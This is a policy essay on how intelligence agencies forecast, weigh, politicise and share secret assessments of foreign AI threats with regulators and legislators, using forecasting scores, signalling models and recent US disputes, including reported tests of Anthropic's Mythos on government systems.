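On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned business leaders that they expected frontier models to exceed "current industry expectations" and transform both cyberattack and defence. They put the timeline at months rather than years (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026).

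They did not name any foreign AI programme or give a probability. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) linked the warning to concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might soon catch up. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that China and Japan had got closer to the best American models "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated".

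Axios cites unnamed officials, and the agencies have not published the estimate of China's progress that turned out to be too slow, so they may have been wrong by a month or by two years. In UK AISI's cyber tests, the lag of Chinese open-weight models shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. These results support the claim that China got closer, but they cannot show what the agencies had expected.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, released Fugu Ultra, a system that switches between publicly available models. The company says this approach can match Anthropic's Mythos. An analyst who ranked countries by the models they train would have placed Japan low, and might not have considered that a company there could combine models made by others.

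The accuracy of the warning itself will be hard to judge because the chiefs did not say which industry expectations they meant or what would have to happen within months. They can say they predicted a serious attack if one occurs next spring, or credit the precautions if none does.

### How often analysts are right

Historians write far more about spectacular failures than about correct forecasts. Agencies could provide a fairer picture by recording how accurate their forecasts prove to be, but most do not, according to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021).

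One Canadian government unit has let researchers check its work. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 of its analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a probability in internal drafts. In 94% of cases, the outcome they had rated more likely occurred.

A forecast of 51% is much less useful than one of 99%, so Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, the average squared error:

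B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Canadians scored 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the overall rate at which the events happened would have scored 0.240.

The analysts were too cautious, especially on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this by making each probability more extreme:

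t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

The correction worked best with a = 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75% into about 92%. It cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. But Mandel and Barnes chose a using the same forecasts, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. They warn other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own records.

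The 1,514 forecasts were about two-thirds of the 2,315 that the team could in principle have scored. Most of the others had no number attached or were too vague to judge true or false. When Mandel and Barnes treated the forecasts without numbers as fifty-fifty guesses, the score was still only 0.097. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they later scored 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely". The results were again very good but too cautious, and the researchers found no evidence that easy topics explained them.

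These results are encouraging, but they concern political events within about a year, in countries the analysts had often studied for a long time. A typical forecast was that a country was very unlikely to start a war in the next six months. An analyst estimating what an unreleased Chinese model can do has few earlier cases to learn from, and may never find out whether the estimate was right.

Agencies could still score some forecasts about AI. For instance, an analyst could give the probability that a Chinese open-weight model will match GPT-5.5 on CAISI's hacking tests by June 2027. CAISI's published results would settle the forecast, and CAISI would not need to know about it. A poor record on such questions would be a reason to doubt the analyst's judgements about secret models, though a good record would not prove them right.

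### Can agencies prevent such failures?

Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence about an enemy is usually ambiguous and leaders interpret it through what they already believe. He thought reforms help only slightly because each has drawbacks. As in the search for hidden projects, an agency that warns more readily misses fewer threats but raises more false alarms, and leaders learn to ignore it. If the agency appoints someone to argue against every conclusion, colleagues soon treat the objections as a formality. Betts therefore wanted leaders to make plans that would hold up even if an intelligence estimate was wrong.

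Other researchers reply that agencies can make fewer mistakes even if they can't eliminate them. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports on a tournament in which 743 people outside the agencies made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some forecasters were consistently better than others, so the results were not just luck. Training in probability and working in teams that shared information were associated with greater accuracy.

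Structured methods have a mixed record. In the best-known one, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, analysts list several explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. It might have helped in 1947, when the calcium shipments fitted one explanation much better than another. But in an experiment that Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami published in 2018, analysts trained in the method were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no set method. Averaging several people's judgements worked better.

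US agencies have also run an internal prediction market, where staff trade on whether events will happen. A 2018 study found it more accurate than the agencies' written reports, based on analysts' estimates of the probabilities the reports implied. A critique, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that the same analysts' personal forecasts were as accurate as the market's. The problem may therefore have been the reports' vague wording, or how readers interpreted it, more than the analysts' judgement.

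Many analysts dislike being scored at all. Some quoted by MITRE, an American research non-profit, say that a good warning has to come early, before they can be confident. This is a fair objection to simply counting right and wrong answers, but a weaker one to scoring probabilities, because an analyst can warn early by raising the estimated probability of a threat from 2% to 15% and explaining why.

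Both sides are partly right, but they are largely addressing different questions. The forecasting studies measure average accuracy over many questions, whereas Betts was concerned with rare surprises that can change the course of a war. The Canadian analysts put the probability on the wrong side of 50% in about 90 of 1,514 forecasts, and one of those errors could matter more than all the rest. Scoring forecasts and training analysts cost little and probably help, but they do not justify an AI policy that works only if the agencies' best estimate is right.

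The practical advice in the Five Eyes statement meets Betts's test quite well. The cybersecurity chiefs told companies to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, disconnect anything that doesn't need to be online and rehearse for a break-in. These steps will make a hospital safer whether the next dangerous model comes from China in two months or from California in two years.

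## Incentives to understate or overstate a threat

An agency that has estimated a threat correctly must still decide whether to warn anyone. A warning can prevent harm, but it can also lead to needless restrictions or expose the person who supplied the information. These outcomes affect agencies and regulators to different degrees, so the two can disagree about when to warn even if they agree on how likely the threat is.

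### When a warning is worth its cost

Suppose analysts think a foreign company has a dangerous unreleased model with probability p. Let M be the harm from a miss, where the threat is real and the agency has kept quiet, F the harm from a false alarm, and S the harm from exposing a source.

If the agency stays silent, its expected cost is pM. If it warns, it pays S whether or not the threat is real, and F only if the threat is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F + S. It should warn when

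pM > (1 − p)F + S

which is the same as

p > (F + S) / (M + F)

Suppose M = 20 and F = 1. If the evidence is a satellite photograph that the agency can share freely, S is 0, and the agency should warn when the probability that the threat is real exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If the evidence comes from one engineer inside the company, S might be 10, and the threshold rises to 11/21, or about 52%. If S is as large as M, the agency never gains by warning, however sure it is.

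A false alarm may lead a regulator to restrict a harmless product and then defend the decision in court, but unlike an intelligence agency, the regulator does not lose the source. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the threshold can move.

| Who decides, and on what evidence | M | F | S | Warn above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 20 | 5 | 0 | 20% |
| Agency with evidence it can share | 20 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
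| Agency with one insider | 20 | 1 | 10 | 52% |
| Agency with one insider, recently blamed for a miss | 40 | 1 | 10 | 27% |
| Agency with evidence it can share, recently blamed for a false alarm | 20 | 10 | 0 | 33% |
| Government that counts the regulator's false-alarm costs and the agency's source | 20 | 5 | 10 | 60% |

From the regulator's point of view, the agency with the photograph warns too much, because it reports threats that are 5 to 20% likely, which the regulator would not act on. The agency with the insider warns too little. If its analysts put the chance of a secret hacking model at 30%, it would not tell the regulator, who would want to know.

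The regulator may be wrong about this. A head of government who wanted both to protect the source and to avoid needless restrictions would wait until the probability reached 60%, which is longer than the agency would wait.

The rule also affects how much a regulator can learn from an agency's silence. If the agency relies on photographs, its silence means that analysts put the probability of a threat below 5%. If it is protecting an insider, they might put it at 50%. A regulator seldom knows which kind of evidence the agency has, so it should not find silence very reassuring.

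So far M has stood for harm that a warning would prevent entirely. If a warning would prevent only half of that harm, M falls from 20 to 10, and the agency with the insider would have to be certain before it gave a warning. Agencies therefore have less reason to warn a body that can do little with the information. An intelligence officer might well doubt that telling CAISI, which relies on voluntary agreements, would prevent enough harm to justify risking a source.

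### A biased adviser

Instead of deciding whether to issue a warning, an agency could give the regulator its estimate of the threat's probability and let the regulator apply its own threshold. This works only if the regulator can trust the estimate.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different action. They found that the adviser in effect reports only a range containing the truth. Lecture notes from Columbia University give a simple case that is easy to apply to a regulator.

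Let the severity of a foreign threat be a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agency knows θ and the regulator does not. The regulator wants restrictions set at θ, while the agency wants them at θ + b, where b is the agency's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the level of restrictions set and the level it wanted.

Suppose b is 0.1. If the regulator believed exact reports, an agency that observed 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the agency would then add more, and soon nobody could take an exact figure at face value. But the agency can still credibly report "low" or "high". Let a be the boundary between the two. The regulator responds to "low" with the middle of the lower interval, a/2, and to "high" with the middle of the upper one, (1 + a)/2. At the boundary the agency must like both responses equally,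 so the level it wants has to lie halfway between them:

a + b = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2]

a = ½ − 2b

With a bias of b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the regulator sets its restrictions at 0.15 after a "low" report and 0.65 after a "high" one. An agency that observes 0.3 wants restrictions of 0.4, midway between the two. Below 0.3 it prefers to report "low", and above 0.3 it prefers "high", so it has no reason to lie. A third credible message would require a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25 the boundary reaches 0, so the agency would always report "high" and the regulator would learn nothing.

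An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model contrasts it with a job interview, where the employer learns nothing from an applicant's claim to be a good employee because every applicant makes it. An agency and a regulator usually have more in common than an employer and an applicant do, since both want to prevent an attack.

If an agency favours strong restrictions, its "high" warning covers 70% of the range of threat levels and is therefore vague, while its "low" report is fairly precise. If an agency is equally biased towards weak restrictions, the boundary between "low" and "high" moves from 0.3 to 0.7, and the "low" report becomes the vague one.

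In this example, the regulator's average squared error is 0.083 without any report, 0.031 with the two messages, and 0.01 if the regulator lets the agency set the restrictions. A regulator might therefore want to defer to a mildly biased agency, but the restrictions would then always be too strict, and nobody outside the agency could check them.

Agencies also have more than one reader. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) shows that an adviser can sometimes inform people with a public message when it could not credibly inform them in private. Suppose an agency wants a minister to react much more strongly than the minister would choose, perhaps to win a larger budget, and wants a regulator to react less strongly by the same amount, perhaps because the agency hopes to use similar models itself. If these biases are large enough, neither the minister nor the regulator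 could believe a private report. But if both get the same report and the agency cares equally about their reactions, the biases cancel and the agency does best by telling the truth. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for the report that the minister received rather than a version written for regulators.

The model assumes that the regulator knows the agency's bias and that the agency faces no penalty for lying. In reality, the bias depends on what the agency and the politicians it answers to stand to gain.

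### Budgets, blame and rivalry

An agency that reports a growing threat can ask for more money to deal with it. The missile gap partly fits this pattern. The US Air Force, which stood to receive new missiles, made the highest forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, and the Army and Navy, its rivals for money, made the lowest. But the CIA had no missiles to buy, and its forecasts were also far too high, so most of its error must have had another cause.

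*China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that a new CIA unit briefs American AI companies on where China's work is advancing or struggling. The unit has a reason to make Chinese progress look important, but its readers are unusually well informed and may notice if a briefing makes no technical sense. The report is evidence that the CIA's mission has grown, but it doesn't show that the agency has distorted anything.

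Other parts of the intelligence community are shrinking. The DNI's office lost about 40% of its staff in 2025, and the CIA's director has promised to cut more than 1,000 positions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. Managers who fear further cuts may want to link their teams' work to a White House priority such as AI.

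Blame also changes an agency's threshold for reporting a threat, which may explain the "accountability ping-pong" over Iraq. An agency that has just been blamed for a miss treats the next one as more serious. In the table, doubling M lowers the threshold for an agency with an insider from 52% to 27%, so at 30% it would now report the secret hacking model it had previously kept quiet about.

Fear of blame probably leads agencies to warn too much about AI when their evidence is easy to share, because a successful attack shows everyone that they missed a threat, while a false alarm about a secret model may never be discovered.

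Rivalry between agencies can correct a tendency to understate or overstate a threat if readers see both sides, but it can also stop agencies from combining their views. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), the analytical group of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), writes assessments that draw on several agencies. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-authoring them in 2025. The Daily Herald's *Top US spy agencies feud over turf, mission* traces the quarrel to a task force that the DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, set up in April 2025. CIA officials thought the task force was bypassing the rules for sharing and declassifying secrets, while Gabbard's officials complained that the CIA was denying it access to intelligence.

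Gabbard's office said it worked with the CIA every day, and by November 2026 the CIA had resumed co-authoring some assessments. During such a dispute, a reader who gets one agency's report on a Chinese laboratory may not know that another agency disagrees with it.

### What policymakers want to hear

Politicisation means bending intelligence judgements to fit what policymakers want to hear. The political scientist Joshua Rovner studied it in his book *Fixing the Facts*. According to SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, his American cases are Lyndon Johnson's handling of intelligence on Vietnam, the Nixon and Ford administrations' treatment of estimates of the Soviet Union, and George W. Bush's case for war in Iraq. He also compares the United States with Britain.

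Rovner found that the pressure usually starts when leaders publicly commit to a controversial policy. They then need support at home, and intelligence is especially persuasive because voters assume that the agencies know things nobody else does. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) describes the resulting estimates as unusually certain, with little attention to ambiguous evidence. It adds that intelligence officers can let their own policy preferences affect their conclusions.

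A policymaker's displeasure has the same effect as S in the threshold rule, because analysts suffer it whether or not their warning is true. If the displeasure is set at 5, an agency with evidence it can share will wait for a probability of 29% before warning, instead of 5%. If the policymaker wants the warning, the reward enters the rule as a negative number. With F = 1, a reward of 1 lowers the threshold to zero, so the agency gains by warning even of a threat it considers extremely unlikely.

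*What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) sorts politicisation into four forms. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, worked on the National Security Council staff under Biden and, briefly, Trump. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Form | Past case | Hypothetical AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manipulation | In 1967 General William Westmoreland lowered estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam over a CIA analyst's objections | An official orders analysts to change "unlikely" to "likely" |
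| Indirect pressure | The Nixon and Ford administrations pressed for harsher judgements of Soviet weapons without ordering any | A minister keeps sending back an assessment of a Chinese company with the same question |
| Cherry-picking | Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon office passed raw reports to senior officials outside normal channels | A government declassifies one alarming test score and keeps the reassuring ones secret |
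| Retaliation | In January 2025 Trump revoked the clearances of 51 former officers who had spoken about Russian election interference | An analyst who doubts the official view of distillation loses a clearance |

Curlee thinks direct manipulation is the easiest form to recognise and perhaps the rarest. Indirect pressure is harder to prove, because analysts who give in can tell themselves they were persuaded.

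### The dismissals of 2025

Days after Trump returned to office, the White House asked the NIC whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. A finding that it had would have helped the administration deport Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The NIC found no such direction. Curlee, who had passed on the request, writes that Gabbard's chief of staff pressed the acting chair to "rethink" the finding and that the chair refused.

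In May 2025 Gabbard fired the acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025). Her office said the two had opposed Trump and that she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. It gave no examples of their opposition, according to the broadcaster WOKV.

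The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that the American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only months. Trump called this "flat out wrong", according to Saudi Gazette's *Pentagon fires intelligence chief after Iran attack assessment* (2025). In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Senator Mark Warner accused the administration of treating intelligence as "a loyalty test" in his office's *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner* (2025).

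The evidence of retaliation is stronger for the NIC than for the DIA. Gabbard's office gave a political reason for its dismissals, which followed an attempt to change the finding. The Pentagon gave no official reason for removing Kruse. According to Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025), Hegseth also fired the head of the Navy Reserve and a special forces commander that day, so the Iran assessment may not have been the only motive.

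In the dispute over Venezuela, the White House wanted the assessment to show a larger threat than analysts had found, and in the dispute over Iran it wanted a smaller one. A regulator who assumes that political pressure always inflates threat assessments will therefore sometimes adjust them in the wrong direction.

The administration says it is restoring objectivity. The CIA has retracted or revised several earlier reports, including one on white women's role in violent extremism, and its director, John Ratcliffe, said they fell short of its standards of impartiality. Stabile (2026) examined one of these reports in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* and found its analysis strong. Curlee accepts part of Ratcliffe's criticism of a 2016 assessment of Russian election interference, which was rushed and included an unreliable dossier over senior analysts' objections. But a bipartisan Senate committee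 had endorsed the assessment, and she argues that its flaws did not justify a criminal investigation of a former CIA director.

Complaints of politicisation also predate Trump. Rovner recounts in *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* that in 2015 analysts accused officials at US Central Command of "improperly reworking" their conclusions to make the war against Islamic State look more successful. In a survey that year, described by The Intercept (2024), over 65% of respondents at the command believed that someone had suppressed or distorted their analysis. The figure overstates political interference because it includes editorial disagreements and conflicts with earlier analysis. Wiggins (2025) takes no side in the recent disputes but calls the present period one of politicisation "with little precedent".

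### Has anyone distorted reporting on AI?

There is little direct proof that any agency has distorted its reporting on foreign AI. The known disputes since 2025 concern Venezuela, Iran, elections and domestic extremism, and a news search found no comparable case about AI. This is only weak evidence that the reporting is honest, because the assessments are secret and an analyst who avoids a subject out of fear leaves no document that could leak.

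Policymakers could want either a low or a high estimate of the threat from China's AI. A president who hopes to sell more chips to China would welcome a low estimate, and one who wants to loosen safety rules to win an AI race would welcome a high one.

Rovner's findings suggest looking first at questions on which officials have already taken a public position, such as distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, belittled models built on it five months before the NSA and two other agencies called it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. That sequence is equally consistent with political pressure and with Kratsios having seen the agencies' evidence before they published it. Nothing public shows that anyone pressured the agencies.

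Some evidence also suggests that the agencies did not deliberately exaggerate. Officials told Axios that China had caught up faster than the agencies expected. If the agencies had been inflating Chinese progress to win money, their forecasts should have been too high.

An outside reviewer with access to old assessments could check whether the errors mostly run in one direction, because honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth. If an agency made ten unrelated forecasts of Chinese models' scores and was equally likely to be too high or too low each time, the chance of all ten missing in the same direction would be about 0.2%. But real errors may share an innocent cause, such as a wrong chip count, so the reviewer would also have to check whether drafts changed after they reached political appointees.

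### Do the protections for analysts work?

Congress and the agencies added several protections after the Iraq failure. The directive that defines "likely" also protects disagreement, for example through notes that record a minority view. Analysts can take complaints of bias to an ombudsman instead of a superior who may be the source of the pressure.

A dissent note is more likely to preserve a correct view than to get anyone to act on it. The Army and Navy were closest to the truth about Soviet missiles, and the Department of Energy was right about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but neither view prevailed. The claim about the tubes reached the public while the dissents stayed classified. Dissents can also be wrong, as the State Department's doubts about Sverdlovsk were. A regulator who receives an assessment should ask for the dissents and examine their reasons, especially if the dissenting agency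 has more technical knowledge.

Professional norms matter because they discourage lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a penalty for lying to the biased-adviser model. An adviser who dislikes lying may still distort the truth, but can reveal more of it than one who lies freely.

The NIC and DIA cases are good evidence that these norms can hold, because analysts in both agencies delivered conclusions that the president did not want. Their leaders lost their jobs, however, and the next team may be more cautious about doing the same. Curlee also describes a failure of her own. In Baghdad in 2005, a general deleted a graph of rising attacks from her slides an hour before he was due to speak to the president, and she printed the altered version. The public hears about analysts who stand firm because they get fired. Those who give way may say nothing for twenty years, so the known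 cases probably make the norms look stronger than they are.

The number of CIA employees worried about political influence on analysis has risen significantly since Trump's return, according to the agency ombudsman's annual survey, as reported in an Atlantic article quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026). The results are unpublished, the survey is voluntary, and nobody has said how many people answered. Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027, told Reuters that a separate survey required by law showed "very real political pressure" in 2025. Himes has an interest in that finding because he is preparing investigations of his political opponents, but it is consistent with the ombudsman's survey.

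Neither survey shows that the ombudsman stopped any interference. Curlee points out that the community-wide ombudsman works inside the DNI's office and answers to the officials whom analysts may be complaining about. She wants Congress to give the ombudsman an inspector general's protections and a direct reporting line to the oversight committees. She would write the analytic standards into law, so that a director who withdrew a report would have to explain the decision to those committees and preserve any dissents. She would also bind agency heads to the findings of the panel that hears appeals over lost clearances, which they can currently ignore. Curlee concedes that sceptics have reason to doubt whether any of these reforms could restrain an administration willing to bend the law.

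Regulators can make some simple checks themselves. In July 2026 the White House declassified a three-page CIA note to support its claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. Curlee noticed that the note had no date, serial number, authoring office, description of its sources or standard terms for likelihood. A CIA note on Venezuela in the same release had all of these. If a regulator receives an intelligence summary about a foreign AI model that lacks these details, it should ask for the original before acting.

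## What secrecy keeps from regulators and legislators

A regulator who asks for an original intelligence report may be refused, have to wait or receive a shortened version. In the United States, a report passes through several people between the intelligence officer and the civilian official, and any of them can block or shorten it.

### From an engineer to CAISI

Suppose the officer whom the engineer told about a secret hacking model works for the CIA, and the agency judges the threat likely enough to report. The engineer could be killed if the report leaked, so the CIA classifies it Top Secret and sends it to a short list of readers. CAISI is on that list only if someone thought to add it.

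The CIA can also mark the report ORCON ("originator controlled"), which means readers need the CIA's permission to pass it on. ODNI's 2012 guidance, *Application of Dissemination Controls*, tells agencies not to use the marking where other controls would do. They may use it to protect a source that a foreign government could shut down, and for cybersecurity risk assessments that need a small readership. A report on a foreign hacking model could qualify on both grounds.

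Departments with their own intelligence offices can share the report more easily. If the State Department's intelligence office receives it, the office can show it to officials who work directly for the Secretary of State without asking the CIA. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has no office in the intelligence community, so someone who already had the report would have to ask the CIA on CAISI's behalf, list the proposed readers and explain how they would use it.

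The CIA should review the request within three days and normally decide within seven, or within 24 hours if it is urgent. It must justify a refusal in writing, and the agency that asked can appeal to the DNI. The deadlines start only when an agency makes a request, and CAISI can't request a report it doesn't know exists.

Recipients of an ORCON report need further permission before they take any "investigative, operational, or legal action" based on it. If Commerce officials learned from such a report that a shell company was buying chips for the engineer's employer, they could not open a case against the shell company until the CIA agreed.

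CAISI also needs staff who are cleared to read the report and a secure room for them to read it in. A Top Secret clearance can take many months, and normally only US citizens can get one, which rules out many of the AI researchers who work in the United States. Staff can't take their phones or laptops into the room. An evaluator can't compare the report there with test logs on an ordinary office server, or discuss it afterwards with the uncleared colleague who ran the tests.

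### What a tearline leaves out

Agencies can get round some of these obstacles with a tearline, a version of a report that gives its substance without identifying the source or the method. The name comes from paper reports, which had a line marking the part a reader could tear off and share. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, also from 2012, requires a tearline to be consistent with the original. The agency may leave out, among other things, details that identify the source, counterintelligence information and anything a foreign government supplied on condition of secrecy.

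If an ORCON report contains threat information, the agency must normally issue a tearline with it. Finished assessments that combine several kinds of intelligence are exempt, as are National Intelligence Estimates and the President's Daily Brief. The CIA's finished assessment of a company might therefore have no tearline, even if the engineer's raw report on the same company has one. Recipients can request a tearline and propose its wording. The agency should answer routine requests within a week and urgent ones within 24 hours.

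The table shows what might happen to the engineer's report. The details are invented.

| Original report | Tearline | What CAISI can no longer judge |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer works on training data and heard about the trials from two colleagues | A potentially credible source reports the following | Whether the source saw the results |
| The model broke into 11 of 14 test networks, starting with a stolen employee password | The model can break into corporate networks | How hard the tests were |
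| The trials ended on 3 November | The trials were recent | Whether the company's newest public model has the same skills |
| No intercept or document supports the account | (nothing) | Whether a second tearline comes from the same person |

The directive provides two labels, "potentially credible" and "undetermined", for the sources of unevaluated threats inside the United States. An informant with ten years of accurate reports and one with a single lucky guess could get the same label. Agencies are supposed to add whatever context they can without exposing the source, but that may be very little when only twenty people in a laboratory know the secret.

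The last row of the table can cause a large error. Suppose CAISI's staff think there is a 10% chance that the model exists, and that they would be four times as likely to receive such a tearline if it exists as if it doesn't. One tearline should raise their estimate to about 31%, and two independent ones should raise it to 64%. If both come from the same engineer, the estimate should stay at about 31%, but the staff have no way of knowing that the two share a source.

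Better descriptions of sources would help regulators and legislators. ODNI's *ICD 208*, a directive on making reports more useful, calls for guidance on how to describe sourcing at different classification levels.

### Evidence that nobody can show in public

Even if Commerce believes the tearline it receives, it may not be able to base a rule on it. An American regulator making an ordinary rule usually has to publish the proposal and the main evidence for it, then answer comments. A company that dislikes the rule can sue, and judges may strike it down if the published record doesn't support it. The statement "A potentially credible source reports" would not be enough support.

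Prosecutors also have difficulty using secret evidence. When they try a chip smuggler, the judge can let them replace a secret document with a summary, but only if the defendant can still mount much the same defence. If the summary isn't good enough and the government won't release the original, the judge can dismiss the charge. Investigators therefore often use a secret tip to find evidence they can show in court, such as a shipping record.

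The American law against TikTok shows how differently legislators and judges can treat secret evidence. In March 2024, straight after a classified briefing, a House committee voted 50–0 for a bill to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The secret evidence may have won votes in Congress. When TikTok challenged the resulting law, the government gave the courts classified evidence that the company's lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025 but relied only on the public record, which included the amount of data TikTok collects and Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the state.

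Export controls are an exception, because Congress has freed them from most of the usual rule-making procedure and court review. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off for all customers. It said officials' security concern did not justify the order, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but not uniquely so, and that adversaries would gain if defenders lost them.

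Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* describes this as the first time the United States applied export controls directly to an AI model, on a contested legal basis. The order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's models were available again by 1 July, according to Lawfare, an American national security law publication. The government had acted within days, faster than ordinary rule-making allows, but outsiders had no full account of its evidence to help them judge the order.

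Companies can also ignore a warning if they can't see the evidence for it. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned publicly that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but put part of its evidence in a classified annex. Small carriers kept buying the equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese AI. The Homeland Security Committee says carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, so secrecy was at most one reason they ignored the warning.

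### Which committees see the secrets

Members of Congress, unlike their staff, don't need security clearances, but they see only what the agencies or their own committees show them. The intelligence committees, the agencies' main overseers, have cleared staff, secure rooms and regular briefings, but they don't write most technology law. Under the ORCON guidance, agencies are to approve reports in advance for "Congressional oversight committees" where they can, and to answer urgent requests on those committees' behalf within 24 hours.

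In the Senate, bills on AI chip exports go to the Banking Committee. *AI and the American Dream* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), the official record of the committee's hearing on 11 June 2026, lists four witnesses in open session: one from an industry association, two from think tanks and one from the research institute AI Now. None worked for an intelligence agency. Three days earlier, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had complained in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the committee needed to hear directly from Trump administration officials.

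Warren used the hearing to press for three bills that would ban exports of advanced AI chips to China, restrict chipmaking equipment and help officials track smuggled chips. The partial transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) shows that she based her questions on a New York Times report and prosecutors' allegations of smuggling. She asked David Feith, who had left the National Security Council the year before, how worried senators should be about chips reaching the wrong hands. He replied, "Very worried." Feith may have seen good evidence while in government, but he could not have described it in an open hearing.

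Committees other than the intelligence committees can obtain secrets if they push for them, as the two House committees that investigated Chinese AI did. But those two committees can't use the findings in their classified annex to persuade voters or the companies that use Chinese models.

Access to secret intelligence does not make legislators agree about AI either. After a 2023 Senate Intelligence Committee hearing, Axios' *Senate Intel gets in on the AI conversation* (2023) reported that lawmakers were "all over the place" on AI, including the senators who could see sensitive sources and methods.

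### What Mark Warner said about Mythos

Mark Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and also sits on the Banking Committee. At the June hearing he argued that companies should have to submit their most advanced models for testing before release. In support, he said General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks.

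Rudd wasn't there, so nobody could ask him what "broke into" meant. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Twelve days later an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account, in a story also carried by the Georgia radio station WGAU (2026). The official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested government systems together and that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean Mythos could exploit them in that time.

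Finding a weakness in a network is not the same as breaking into it, so the two accounts differ a great deal. Both men had reasons to tell the story their way, since Warner wanted mandatory testing and an official might well play down weaknesses in the government's own networks. Warner had made a similar claim in April, when Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’* quoted him as saying that Mythos could "literally break into almost any of our most secure systems". By June he was saying that it had done so. His prepared speech presenting his testing bill in July, published as Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), did not mention Mythos.

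Some security experts thought the alarm was exaggerated. In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), Jake Williams said that classified networks are hard to attack because an intruder first has to get onto them. Adrian Sanabria said that all the evidence since Mythos came out suggested it needed an expert's direction to find significant flaws. Both are on IANS's faculty of security advisers, and neither claimed to know the results of the secret test. Williams's point is a good one about attacks from the internet, but less reassuring if the attacker has recruited an employee.

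Straight Arrow found that social media users soon turned Warner's remark into the claim "NSA confirms a breach". Shashank Joshi, who had quoted the remark in The Economist, wrote that it would be wrong to take it literally and that he should have added caveats.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos are much easier to assess. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the company gave the model 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows. Mythos crashed the system with 18 of them and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. Anthropic has an interest in impressive results, and because the flaws were already public, the test did not show how well Mythos finds new ones. But readers know how many flaws the company tried and can ask whether they were a fair sample.

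Rudd could have given similar figures without naming any flaws: how many systems the testers tried, how many they took control of, what access they started with and how much human experts helped. The NSA might answer that even these figures would help an attacker choose a target. But Warner had already said publicly that almost every system was compromised, so the further harm would probably have been small.

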